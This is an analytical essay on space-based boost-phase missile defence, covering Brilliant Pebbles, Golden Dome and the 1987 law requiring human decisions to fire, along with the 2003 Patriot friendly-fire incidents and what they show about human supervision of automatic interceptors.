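An interceptor in low orbit circles the Earth in about an hour and a half, so it cannot stay above a missile base. The number of interceptors needed to always have one within reach of the base depends on how far each can travel.

Suppose a pebble can travel a distance R in the time available. It then covers a circle with an area of πR². The sphere on which the pebbles orbit has an area of 4πr², where r is their distance from the centre of the Earth. Dividing the second area by the first gives the number of pebbles:

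N = 4πr² / πR² = 4(r/R)²

At an altitude of 500 kilometres, r is 6,871 kilometres. A pebble that flies for 80 seconds at 6 kilometres per second has a reach, R, of 480 kilometres. N is then 4 × (6,871/480)², so about 820 pebbles must be in orbit to keep an average of one within reach of any given place. Because R is squared, halving the flight time would quadruple N.

The estimate leaves out several things that would raise it:

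- It allows for only one missile. If 100 rose together from the same small area, the defence would need 100 pebbles within reach and about 82,000 in orbit.
- An average of one is no guarantee. If the pebbles were scattered at random, a given place would have none within reach about 37 percent of the time. Regular spacing helps, but orbits crowd together near their northern and southern limits and leave thinner cover at the equator.
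- It assumes that the pebble reaches full speed at once and meets the missile at its own altitude, when in fact it must accelerate and then dive towards a missile that is still climbing.
- It assumes that every pebble works and every shot hits.

Two other omissions have the opposite effect. The Eastport panel's figures showed that a wider launch area brings more weapons within reach. A defence that ignores the polar regions also needs fewer weapons, though leaving out everything beyond 60 degrees of latitude reduces the number by only about 13 percent.

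The time available depends mostly on how long the enemy missile burns. In 1990 the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller, who supported the plan, published a model for sizing the constellation against the Soviet SS-18, a missile with ten warheads. The model allowed about 600 seconds from launch to the release of the last warhead. Stein and colleagues point out that a pebble that hit an SS-18 at 595 seconds would be too late to stop nine of the ten warheads. They estimate that the SS-18's engines burn for only 245 to 264 seconds, and the smaller Soviet Topol burned for 186. The physicist Richard Garwin argued in 1990 that the Soviets could build missiles that burned for only 100 seconds if they accepted a lighter payload.

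The table applies the formula to these cases, assuming that a pebble flies at 6 kilometres per second and sets off 45 seconds after the missile's launch. It uses 7,000 pebbles because Wood considered that number reasonable.

| Missile and deadline for hitting it | Seconds after launch | Reach of a pebble | Pebbles in orbit for each one within reach | Within reach, out of 7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
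| SS-18, last warhead released | 600 | 3,330 km | 17 | 410 |
| SS-18, engines stop | 250 | 1,230 km | 125 | 56 |
| Topol, engines stop | 186 | 846 km | 264 | 27 |
| Garwin's fast-burning missile | 100 | 330 km | 1,730 | 4 |

The same 7,000 pebbles could shoot at about 400 missiles from one area under the most generous assumption, but at only 4 under the harshest. Wood thought the defence might need 100,000 pebbles in the worst case, in which the Soviets gathered their mobile launchers together and fired everything at once.

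### The reviews of 1989

Monahan commissioned several reviews before committing himself. One came from JASON, a group of prominent scientists who advise the government on defence and other technical questions. They reported in autumn 1989 that there did not appear to be "any obvious technological show-stopper", and they thought it made sense for the pebbles to operate autonomously. Like the Eastport panel, they accepted some wasted shots, because the extra pebbles would probably cost less than a central battle manager and the defence would not depend on a few components that were hard to protect.

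JASON also listed unsolved problems: readily available parts might not perform well enough, commercial electronics were not built to withstand nearby nuclear explosions, and some possible Soviet countermeasures were serious. Baucom learned from the programme's chief scientist, O'Dean Judd, that the phrase about show-stoppers was meant as an endorsement the press could not misconstrue, so it should not be taken as a finding that the system would work.

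The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the secretary of defense, reached much the same conclusion in December, finding technical problems but no fundamental flaws. In a third review, one team invented Soviet countermeasures and another tried to answer them. The teams concluded that Brilliant Pebbles faced the same countermeasures as the other space-based parts of the defence and no others, and they recommended building in more protection. These reviews gave good grounds for continuing the research, but the reviewers were judging a concept because nobody had yet flown a pebble.

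### Disputes over effectiveness

The SDI office's planners expected to counter the fast-burning missiles Garwin described by adding ground-based interceptors, which attack warheads later in their flight. They argued that the Soviets would face a dilemma, because shortening the burn conflicted with carrying better decoys and both were expensive. This is a reasonable defence of using pebbles and ground-based interceptors together, but it also implies that pebbles would lose much of their value against fast-burning missiles.

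Spreading the interceptors out was a better defence against anti-satellite weapons, but an attacker could still open a gap by removing only the pebbles above its own launch sites. If there were 1,000 pebbles with a reach of 480 kilometres, only one or two would be over a given site at a time. They would be moving so fast that others would replace them within a couple of minutes, so the attacker would have to time its launch closely. Opening a gap would be far harder with many thousands of pebbles.

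Cost estimates rose as the design developed. At Wood's price, 100,000 pebbles would cost $10 billion to build. By May 1989, estimates ranged from $250,000 to $1 million per pebble. Henry Cooper, who directed the programme from 1990, later gave a 1991 figure of $11 billion for 1,000 pebbles, or $5.5 million for each pebble built. This figure is not directly comparable with Wood's price because it included launching the pebbles, operating them for 20 years and replacing each one once.

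The SDI office claimed that Brilliant Pebbles would cut the cost of the first phase of the defence from $69 billion to about $55 billion. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1990) found that errors had lowered the $69 billion estimate by $2.1 billion, and overly optimistic assumptions by at least another $5 billion.

After the Cold War the defence had an easier task. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush redirected SDI towards stopping small attacks from anywhere in the world, including accidental launches, and the contractors reduced the constellation to between 700 and somewhat more than 1,000 pebbles. The office simulated such a constellation against 79 of the missiles that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War, and the simulated pebbles intercepted about 69. Against missiles from a submarine off the American coast, they stopped almost two-thirds.

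GAO warned Congress not to take such results as evidence that the pebbles would work. In one group's simulations, every pebble found, tracked and intercepted its target perfectly, and the official in charge called the results the best anyone could expect. Many other simulations gave each pebble an 80 or 90 percent chance of destroying its target. GAO pointed out that this figure is the product of several probabilities, such as those of detecting, tracking and hitting the missile. If each of five such steps succeeds 90 percent of the time, the pebble succeeds only 59 percent of the time. Sending two pebbles would raise the chance of success to 83 percent, if their shared software did not make them fail together.

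Cooper accepted most of GAO's report. He replied that relying on simulations was normal so early in a project, and that his engineers would replace the assumptions with test data as they obtained it, but they obtained very little. During the first flight test, in August 1990, a bolt fired too early and the ground lost contact after 81 seconds. In October 1992 the rocket carrying another test vehicle began to break up, and safety officers destroyed it 55 seconds after launch. Both failures occurred in the launch equipment, so they revealed little about the pebble itself. The vehicle lost in 1992 weighed 30 kilograms, at least twelve times Wood's figure, and was meant to reach 2 kilometres per second, a third of the speed that Canavan and Teller had assumed.

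Even successful flights of single pebbles would not have shown how a thousand would behave together, which was the main issue in the dispute over SDI's software. President Bush wanted to be able to decide on deployment by about 1993, but GAO's *Strategic Defense System* (1990) found that the SDI office would not have run integrated tests of the whole system by then.

### Peaceful launches and mistaken orders

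A defence that attacks rockets soon after launch may attack the wrong ones. Stein and colleagues argue that a modern system that released its interceptors within 15 seconds of a launch would leave practically no time for a decision and might intercept peaceful space launches or research rockets. They were not writing about Brilliant Pebbles, whose designers required a person to enable the constellation first. Until someone did, a satellite launcher could pass safely among the pebbles.

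Once the constellation was enabled, a peaceful launch would have been safe only if the pebbles recognised it as peaceful. The SDI office considered target identification a major technical challenge. The heat of the engine would not always have distinguished a space launcher from a missile, because some launchers are converted missiles. Russia later sold satellite launches on the Dnepr, which used the first two stages of the SS-18 missile and flew from the same silos. A launcher's course would eventually have distinguished it from an attack, but the pebbles would have had to act early. People on the ground could at least have checked whether anyone had announced a launch.

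The change of mission in 1991 made this problem worse. Hundreds of missiles rising from Soviet silos would have been hard to mistake for anything else, but a single accidental launch looks much more like a space launch. Small attacks with no warning also pressure commanders to enable the constellation quickly, or to leave it enabled during a crisis.

Another danger was that the relay would have spread a mistaken or forged order to pebbles over every part of the world as quickly as a legitimate one. The Eastport panel's battle groups would each have needed their own authorisation, but in GAO's description of Brilliant Pebbles, one message enables every pebble. The SDI office listed protection against enemy penetration of the system among the critical issues its tests would have to settle.

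A larger constellation or cheaper pebbles would not have reduced the danger of the pebbles attacking a peaceful launch or of a commander enabling them by mistake. Better sensors would have helped to identify a peaceful launch, but they could not have corrected the commander's mistake.

### The end of the programme

Congress ended Brilliant Pebbles for other reasons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 banned space-based defences and allowed the United States a single site with 100 ground-based interceptors. In November 1991 Congress asked for a defence that complied with the treaty. It left Brilliant Pebbles out of the initial plan but called for "robust funding" of research on them.

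Cooper kept spending heavily on the pebbles because he considered them essential to worldwide protection. At a hearing in April 1992, Senator Sam Nunn, the chairman of the Armed Services Committee, accused him of neglecting the ground-based site that Congress had made the priority. Senator Carl Levin made a similar complaint that August. In Baucom's account, the senators' objections concerned the treaty, the money and the timetable, and neither senator objected that the pebbles would choose their own targets.

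Congress then cut the funding for space-based interceptors from $465 million to $300 million, and in December 1992 the SDI office transferred the programme to the Air Force. The Clinton administration reduced it to basic technology research and renamed it. On 1 December 1993 the Pentagon ordered all work to stop, saying it could afford only one programme for interceptors that worked above the atmosphere, not a separate one based in space.

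## The 1987 law requiring a human decision, and Golden Dome

In December 1987, when Brilliant Pebbles was still one physicist's proposal, Congress barred the government from developing a boost-phase defence that could fire without a human decision. The law remained after the programme ended, and it now bears on Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Donald Trump ordered in January 2025. His order called for, at a minimum, "proliferated space-based interceptors capable of boost-phase intercept", which Stein and colleagues regard as essentially Brilliant Pebbles 35 years later.

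### What the law forbids

Under section 224 of Public Law 100-180, no federal agency may "plan for, fund, or otherwise support the development of command and control systems" that would let a defence against ballistic missiles "initiate the directing of damaging or lethal fire except by affirmative human decision". That decision must come from "an appropriate level of authority". The rule covers a missile's boost phase and its post-boost phase, when the last stage releases the warheads.

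Most rules on human control govern how soldiers use a weapon that already exists. Section 224 applies before the weapon is built, because it prohibits agencies from planning or paying for the command system. It contains no penalty and no duty to report to Congress.

The law requires an affirmative human decision, and failing to intervene does not count as one. A defence that fires unless somebody stops it would therefore break the law, so having a human on the loop is not enough.

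The law covers the early phases of a missile's flight, when people have the least time to decide, but not the much longer phase in which the warheads coast through space. Congress presumably chose the early phases because designers were most tempted to leave people out of them. ARI's 2026 proposal for a five-second minimum before lethal engagements would take the opposite approach by exempting time-critical defensive systems and letting commanders waive the minimum. The 1987 law allows no waiver, but it sets no minimum time, so a decision made in half a second would comply.

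### Whether it is still in force

The code records no repeal of section 224, although Congress has repealed or moved related provisions several times. In 1996 it repealed rules from the SDI years, including a neighbouring section of the same act that had barred the Pentagon from deploying any anti-missile system without a further law. In 2011 it repealed another neighbouring section, on SDI contracts with foreign entities. In December 2024 it moved some missile-defence rules into a new chapter of the code and repealed the old versions. The defence act for fiscal 2026 removed another old provision from the same part of the code.

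The 1987 provision now appears in the notes to section 4205 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Weapon systems for which procurement funding requested in budget*. In the official Code of August 2025, the editors have replaced its text with a summary in which section 224 "prohibited" such development. The provision still binds despite the past tense, because editors cannot repeal a statute by summarising it. They have summarised many neighbouring provisions in the same way, and where Congress has repealed one, they note the repeal.

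The 1987 law probably binds Golden Dome, because it applies to every federal agency and to strategic defence in general. A government lawyer might argue that the rule ended with SDI, because its heading reads "SDI architecture to require human decision making", but the sentence below the heading does not mention SDI.

Section 224 would not apply to all of Golden Dome. According to Breaking Defense's *Space-based interceptor contractors passed first Golden Dome milestone* (2026), the Space Force wants some orbiting interceptors to hit missiles inside the atmosphere, some soon after they leave it, and some midway through their flight. Section 224 covers interceptors that strike while a missile's engines are burning or its last stage is releasing warheads, but not those that strike midway through the flight. It is also unclear whether the law covers interceptors used against hypersonic missiles,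 which the programme is also meant to stop, since some of these missiles glide for most of the way and are not strictly ballistic.

### Who may decide, and how much at once

The law does not define an "appropriate" level of authority. The president would qualify, and so presumably would a general with power delegated by the president. An officer on shift in a command centre might also qualify, if a superior had authorised them beforehand. In practice, decisions that must be made faster would fall to lower-ranking people. Nobody can reach a president, explain the situation and get an answer within 30 seconds, so whoever was already watching the screen would have to decide.

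How much a single decision may cover is less clear. On a lenient reading, switching on the constellation is the affirmative decision, and the interceptors then carry it out. The law concerns the start of firing and does not mention individual shots. The planners of Brilliant Pebbles evidently read it this way, since they had a person enable the pebbles once and left the choice of targets to the machines.

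On a strict reading, nobody can decide to fire until there is a target. Suppose a commander enables the constellation on a Monday, during a crisis, and on Thursday it destroys a rocket. Only software judged on Thursday that the rocket was an attacking missile. If Monday's order satisfies the law, so would an order that someone gave once, on the day the constellation entered service, and never reviewed, and the law would forbid almost nothing.

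That result counts heavily against the most lenient reading. But a separate decision for every missile is not realistic either, because if ten missiles rise together, a 30-second window leaves only three seconds for each. A reasonable compromise is an advance authorisation with real limits, in which one decision may cover an attack in progress, or a stated launch area for some hours of a crisis, after which someone must renew it. Congress did not write such limits into section 224, however, and a programme office under pressure to save seconds would have good reason to prefer the lenient reading.

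People who decide in advance are approving a set of rules. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders*, a 2026 essay on automation in space, warns that at machine speed "governance is whatever was specified before the crisis". It adds that Golden Dome's engineers are making such choices now, whether or not anyone debates them. The essay recommends that contracts require a record of the system's observations and confidence levels, the options it considered and their scores, and the software version in use. It also calls for a named official who can override the system and is accountable for what it does. Such records would let investigators find out why an interceptor fired at the wrong rocket, and might lead to better rules, but only after the event.

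### The time available

The American Physical Society has studied boost-phase defence twice. Its 2003 report concluded that none of the designs it examined would be viable for the foreseeable future, according to Physics Today's *APS Study Points to Severe Limits on Boost-Phase Missile Defense* (2003). Kleppner, Lamb and Mosher (2004), in *Boost-Phase Defense Against Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles*, put the finding a little more mildly, writing that such a defence would be very difficult at best and in some cases impractical.

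The later study, the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), gives times for two North Korean missiles, the liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 and the solid-fuel Hwasong-18, which burns out sooner. Sensors detect each missile only some time after launch. Computers then need some more seconds to produce a firing solution, a prediction of the missile's path accurate enough to aim an interceptor. The table combines the study's figures, in seconds, and the last two rows are calculated from them by subtraction.

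| | Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors detect the launch | 45 | 30 |
| Computers have a firing solution | 65 | 45 |
| Latest moment for a hit that protects the continental United States | 260 | 145 |
| Left for deciding and flying | 195 | 100 |
| Left for flying after a 30-second decision | 165 | 70 |

These intervals are consistent with the estimate in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* that an interceptor has roughly 100 to 200 seconds to reach its target.

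The deadline can fall before a missile's engines stop, since the missile may already be going fast enough to reach an American city. Frederick Lamb, the physicist who chaired the 2025 study, writes in a conference paper, *The "Golden Dome"* (2026), that a solid-fuelled missile from the nearest Russian base could hit Seattle after burning for only 150 seconds. Such missiles typically burn for about 170 seconds.

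The 2025 study mapped where ships or drones would have to be stationed for their interceptors to reach North Korean missiles in time. The maps assume that the interceptors launch as soon as a firing solution exists, "almost automatically, i.e., with no decision time". Even so, an interceptor with a top speed of 5 kilometres per second could not stop a Hwasong-18 headed for Boston from any safe position. It could reach one headed for the West Coast in time from a very small patch of sea, provided that North Korea's defences extended only 100 kilometres offshore. That patch disappeared when the study allowed 30 seconds for a decision.

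In one of the study's cases, the defence would have more time if it protected a smaller area. It has 260 seconds to hit a Hwasong-15 flying towards Los Angeles if it protects both the lower 48 states and the Aleutian Islands in Alaska, and 285 seconds if it protects only the lower 48. Planners could use some of the extra 25 seconds for a human decision, but they would have to choose years before any attack not to protect Alaska.

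### What a person could know by then

A quick decision might not delay the interceptor if an officer made it during tracking, before the first firing solution. That solution comes about 15 seconds after a Hwasong-18 is detected, three times ARI's minimum.

That officer would know very little about the launch, however. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, explained in 2012 that a boost-phase defence must first establish whether a launch is a hostile missile, and only then where it is going. Lamb estimates that the defence would usually need at least 30 seconds after the earliest possible moment for firing to tell whether the rocket is an intercontinental missile on an attacking course, so an officer who decided sooner would not yet know what the rocket was.

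An enemy can make that picture worse by launching decoy rockets alongside the missiles or using missiles that change direction after launch, according to the 2025 study. Both tactics would mislead software as well as people, but they are a particular problem for a human check because the person could resolve the doubt only by waiting.

Firing can also do harm even when the attack is real. An interceptor may stop a missile's engines without destroying the warhead, which would then fall short of its target. A warhead launched from North Korea could come down in China, Russia or Canada and explode there. The 2025 study notes that this would happen during a nuclear war, and probably over thinly populated land. Even so, the choice between risking an American city and risking a place in Canada deserves more thought than an officer can give it in 30 seconds. Governments could make that choice before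 any launch, which is one of the better arguments for advance authorisation.

### What 30 seconds costs

The number of interceptors that a constellation needs grows with the inverse square of each one's reach, as the formula for Brilliant Pebbles showed. An interceptor that flies for 120 seconds at 4 kilometres per second reaches 480 kilometres. If someone spends 30 of those seconds on a decision, it flies for 90 seconds and reaches 360 kilometres. The constellation then has to grow by a factor of

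(480 / 360)² = 1.78

which is 78 percent. The 820 or so interceptors that the formula gave for a reach of 480 kilometres would become about 1,460.

The speed cancels out. If T is the time available for flight when nobody stops to decide, and d is the time the decision takes, the constellation must grow by a factor of (T / (T − d))². The next table uses this formula to show how many more interceptors the defence would need than if it fired automatically, for the two North Korean missiles and the example above.

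| Time for flight with no decision | 5-second decision | 30-second decision | 60-second decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 195 seconds (Hwasong-15) | 5% more | 40% more | 109% more |
| 120 seconds (the example) | 9% more | 78% more | 300% more |
| 100 seconds (Hwasong-18) | 11% more | 104% more | 525% more |

ARI's five seconds would be practical in every row. Half a minute would be practical against a slow-burning missile but would double the constellation needed against a fast-burning one.

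The calculation is rough and leaves out the time an interceptor needs to gather speed. The modelled interceptors in the 2025 study take 50 seconds to burn out. If the interceptor in the example accelerates steadily for that long, it loses the equivalent of 25 seconds of flight at full speed. Its reach falls to 380 kilometres without a decision and 260 with one, and allowing 30 seconds for the decision then requires 114 percent more interceptors instead of 78 percent more.

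The physicists' 2025 study found that 30 seconds of decision time would shorten the reach of its faster interceptor by about 120 kilometres against the Hwasong-15 and 135 kilometres against the Hwasong-18. The simple method gives 150 kilometres at that speed. These results are for interceptors fired from the sea or the air, so they don't directly give the number needed in orbit. The Space Review quotes the 2003 report's estimate that stopping one missile with a "realistic decision time" would take "a thousand or more" orbiting interceptors.

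Lamb's number is higher. He calculates that with only 30 seconds to assess the situation and one interceptor fired at each missile, the United States would need 4,000 interceptors in orbit to defend against one solid-fuelled missile, and 40,000 against ten launched together. He adds that more decision time would increase these numbers substantially. He does not say how many interceptors the 30 seconds account for, but the formula allows a rough estimate. If the deadline lies between 150 and 170 seconds after launch, a fully automatic defence against one missile would need about 1,700 to 2,000 fewer interceptors. With a 150-second deadline, allowing a full minute for assessment would raise the total from 4,000 to about 11,000.

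These sums also show that the government would in effect decide how much human control to keep at the design stage, because designers must assume a decision time to work out how many interceptors to launch. If they assume zero, a later president could order that officers get 30 seconds to decide, but the defence would have gaps until the country put many more interceptors into orbit. A commander who knew about the gaps would be under great pressure to let the system fire automatically.

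### Ways to win the time back

According to the 2025 study, more widely distributed sensors and machine learning might predict a missile's path sooner and speed up the decision to fire, but the improvement has not yet been quantified. If sensors did save ten seconds, designers could use that time to give the officer longer to decide or to launch fewer interceptors, and budget pressure would favour the second use.

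Priedhorsky and Wells (2026), two physicists from the 2025 study group, have proposed launching interceptors before the defence knows the missile's exact course. In *Space-Based Missile Defense with Early Interceptor Launch Strategies*, they simulated interceptors that launch as soon as the defence identifies a threat and then correct their course as tracking improves. Launching earlier would extend each interceptor's reach and so reduce the number needed in orbit, but the interceptors would need motors that can vary their thrust widely. Priedhorsky and Wells did not address the difficult problem of detecting a missile launch so early and reliably.

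The method was meant to allow a smaller constellation, but it could also give an officer time to decide. An interceptor could leave its orbit at once and fly for 30 seconds while the officer studied the picture, and it would attack only if the officer confirmed the order. Waiting for the decision would then not reduce the interceptor's reach. Each false alarm would use up an interceptor, however, because the weapon could hardly return to its place in orbit. The confirmation would also depend on a radio link to a rocket under heavy acceleration. Other governments might see a group of American weapons leave orbit towards their territory and not know that an officer could still call them off.

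Whether this scheme is legal under section 224 would depend on when the "directing" of fire begins. If it begins at launch, the scheme has already broken the law by the time the officer looks at the screen. If it begins when the interceptor receives its final order to attack, the scheme might serve the law's purpose better than a standing authorisation would, because a person would decide about an actual rocket.

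### Golden Dome in late 2026

Golden Dome's interceptors are still at an early stage of development. In April 2026 the Space Force named twelve companies, which hold 20 contracts between them, and the Pentagon has earmarked $3.2 billion for the work, as Breaking Defense reported. The companies pay for their own prototypes and compete for fairly small prizes as they pass four tests, which the programme calls gates:

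- Gate 1 covers the design and tests of components.
- Gate 2 requires a prototype that can go into space.
- Gate 3 requires proof that the prototype works there.
- Gate 4 requires proof that it works as part of the wider Golden Dome system.

Section 224 still applies to this work, even though the companies pay much of the cost. The law covers agencies that plan or "otherwise support" development, and the Space Force plans the competition and supports it with prize money.

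In August General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, announced that Gate 1 had just closed. He had not seen the results but had heard that all the companies looked likely to continue. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he also said the Pentagon would decide on production only after the companies had shown that they could build effective, affordable interceptors in large numbers. Flight tests should begin in 2027. The Space Force intends to demonstrate an "initial capability" in 2028, but its plan for the prizes schedules the first actual interceptions for June 2029.

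The programme is also meant to defend against much larger attacks than earlier policy planned for. Under the U.S. Code's *National missile defense policy*, as Congress enacted it in December 2024, the United States relied on nuclear deterrence against large missile attacks by near-peer rivals. Trump's order calls for a defence against those rivals too. Payload's *NDAA on Golden Dome, Acquisition, Nat Sec Launch* reported that congressional negotiators had added "a next-generation missile defense shield" to the policy in their defence bill for fiscal 2026. By Lamb's figures, stopping even ten missiles would require 40,000 interceptors, and Russia has hundreds of missiles.

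Booz Allen, an American consulting and technology firm, wants to put 1,000 to 2,000 satellites into low orbit under the name Brilliant Swarms, each with a mass of 40 to 80 kilograms. A working paper by David Wright, a physicist who has long criticised missile defence, finds these far too light, according to defensehub's summary in *Golden Dome's Space-Based Missile Defense Has a Physics Problem* (2026). The part that steers into the missile would have a mass of about 95 kilograms with its fuel, not counting the rocket needed to carry it there. In Booz Allen's proposed layout, each satellite would need a mass of 10,900 kilograms to hit a missile during its ascent, if the defence allowed 30 seconds for a decision. Hitting it while the missile's engines still burned would be impossible at the acceleration Wright assumed. Spreading 2,000 satellites more evenly would make a hit possible while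 the engines burned, but each satellite would need a mass of 2,490 kilograms.

Wright's results show that taking time for a decision can also require larger interceptors. Lamb holds an interceptor's reach roughly fixed and calculates how many the defence needs, while Wright holds the number fixed and calculates how large each must be to cover the distance in the time left. Either way, the defence has to put more mass into orbit, and do so repeatedly, because satellites in such low orbits last only four or five years. Wright estimates that Brilliant Swarms would cost $85–105 billion over 20 years, compared with the $25 billion Booz Allen gives for deployment. He acknowledges that many details of the proposal were not public and that the firm said they might change.

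Wright also argues that partial coverage is in practice no coverage, because an enemy can predict the gaps. This is persuasive for a planned attack by a country that can track satellites, but less so for an accidental launch, which would come at a random moment when an interceptor might be in range.

The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome Czar Studying Architecture Options* (2025) reports that Guetlein answered doubts about feasibility in July 2025 by saying that the technology exists and that "we have proven every element of the physics". This reply leaves most of the critics' case unanswered. Lamb and Wright argue that a defence would need too many interceptors, or interceptors that are too heavy, and do not deny that an interceptor can hit a missile. By August 2026 Guetlein was treating scale and cost as open questions, and he had told Congress that the country might not build a large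 constellation if it proved unaffordable. That is a fair answer to the critics, provided that the estimates he receives include realistic time for a decision.

In the remarks Breaking Defense reported, he did not explain who would authorise the interceptors to fire or how long that person would have to decide. *Brilliant Swarms*, Booz Allen's own description of its system, describes satellites that use artificial intelligence and operate "autonomously to detect, track, and intercept ballistic missiles just minutes after launch". This could mean that the satellites act autonomously only after a person has enabled them, as with Brilliant Pebbles. If no person took part at all, section 224 would forbid the government to fund the command system. However, Wright thinks satellites this light could in practice attack warheads only in the middle of their flight, a phase the law does not cover.

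The tests could settle some of this, depending on how the Space Force runs them. If the crew know when the target will launch and already have permission to fire, a hit will show that the interceptor works but not that anyone had time to decide. A harder test would mix missiles with ordinary space launches, give the crew no warning, and subtract the time they take to decide from the time the interceptor has to reach its target.

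## Patriot batteries in 2003: people supervising automatic interceptors

Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and incoming missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft. The three crew members aboard the aircraft died. Every battery had people at its controls, so the war provides rare combat evidence of how well people can supervise automatic interceptors.

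### How a crew runs a battery

The battery's radar detects an object, and its computer classifies it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars). The crew sees these classifications as icons on a screen in the control station, according to MIT Technology Review. In an exchange known as identification friend or foe (IFF), the battery also sends the object a coded radio signal, which a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically. A correct reply identifies a friend, but the lack of one does not prove that the object is an enemy, because a friendly aircraft's equipment may be broken or the aircraft and the battery may be using different codes.

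In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Switching from semi-automatic to automatic therefore moves the human from "in the loop" to "on the loop". The operator can still abort a missile in flight in both modes.

John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), he recalls an engineer telling him that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, the missile defence of the early 1970s. Safeguard was meant to intercept nuclear warheads at the edge of space, whereas Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly and mistakes are much more likely. Hawley's early studies supported the view that the automatic mode was too "brittle" (unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations) to use against aircraft.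 The mode also gave operators few ways to influence the computer's reasoning short of stopping it.

When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. Upgrades from 1988 gave the system a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to direct each step of the engagement. Crews switched to automatic against Iraq's Scud missiles in 1991. Hawley thinks the war left the Army overconfident. It cut crews' training and experience and told them to trust the system. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning of the danger, but he could not persuade the officials who developed the system and its training.

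### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, two British Tornado jets were returning from Iraq to their base in Kuwait. A Patriot missile hit the second jet at about 18,000 feet as it descended, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared indicating an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an IFF query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

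The Patriot computer's criteria covered the flight profile of any anti-radiation missile in the world, and a Tornado descending to land matched them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had a fault, probably in its power supply, that produced no warning in the cockpit. A correct reply to the battery's encrypted IFF signal would have prevented the engagement. All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but it had not been loaded into the battery's system.

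The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The inquiry called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working alone. The crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly if they had had a fuller picture of the air traffic around them.

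The crew had a minute, twelve times the minimum that ARI proposes for lethal decisions, but they had little information to base a decision on. Waiting would have been their best choice, since the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the target had really been a missile, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

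Theodore Postol, a physicist and prominent critic of Patriot, told the Los Angeles Times for *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that, with the Iraqi air force grounded, there was "no reason ever to fire at an airplane". This rule was sensible, but it would not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew did not think they were firing at a plane.

### The F-16

Later in March a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American F-16 fighter, and the fighter's pilot attacked the Patriot's radar, as Fox News reported in *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The pilot believed the battery belonged to the enemy. Nobody died in the attack.

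In this case, the person in the loop who made the mistake was a pilot. Like the Patriot crews, he had to judge a threat from his instruments and had reason to fear that waiting would get him killed. Two friendly forces can endanger each other in this way even if each acts reasonably on the information it has.

### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready.

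On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later traced the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. At battalion headquarters the tactical director, the officer supervising several batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare the launchers. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure.

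The Patriot interceptor flew to where the ballistic missile should have been, switched on its own seeker and found a Navy F/A-18 instead. The Register (2004) identifies the pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk and died instantly. Hawley doubts the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, arguing that he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The commanders' safeguard had also changed the effect of an ordinary order, so although a human decision formally preceded the launch, the person who gave the order did not know he was deciding to fire.

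### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005) judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. Eight interceptions succeeded, the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. The board noted that the missiles were relatively slow and did not break up in flight as the Scuds of 1991 had.

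It also found three weaknesses behind the friendly fire. The encrypted IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises before the war. Air-defence systems shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks, but not a war in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

Arithmetic partly explains that last mismatch. Suppose the computer recognises every real missile and mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile (an invented rate). Over 41,000 flights, it raises about four false alarms. If the enemy fires nine missiles during those flights, nearly a third of the alarms are false. If the enemy fires 900, fewer than one alarm in 200 is false. A crew that trusts every alarm would therefore do well against 900 missiles and badly against nine, even though the software is equally accurate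 in both cases.

The board wanted operators to have more oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also suggested safe corridors for returning aircraft. These changes could help a crew question an icon on its display, but only if its members understood the battle well enough to know when. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that, according to an Army briefing, twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of other air traffic.

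### What Hawley found

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". His question led to Hawley's assessment for the Army.

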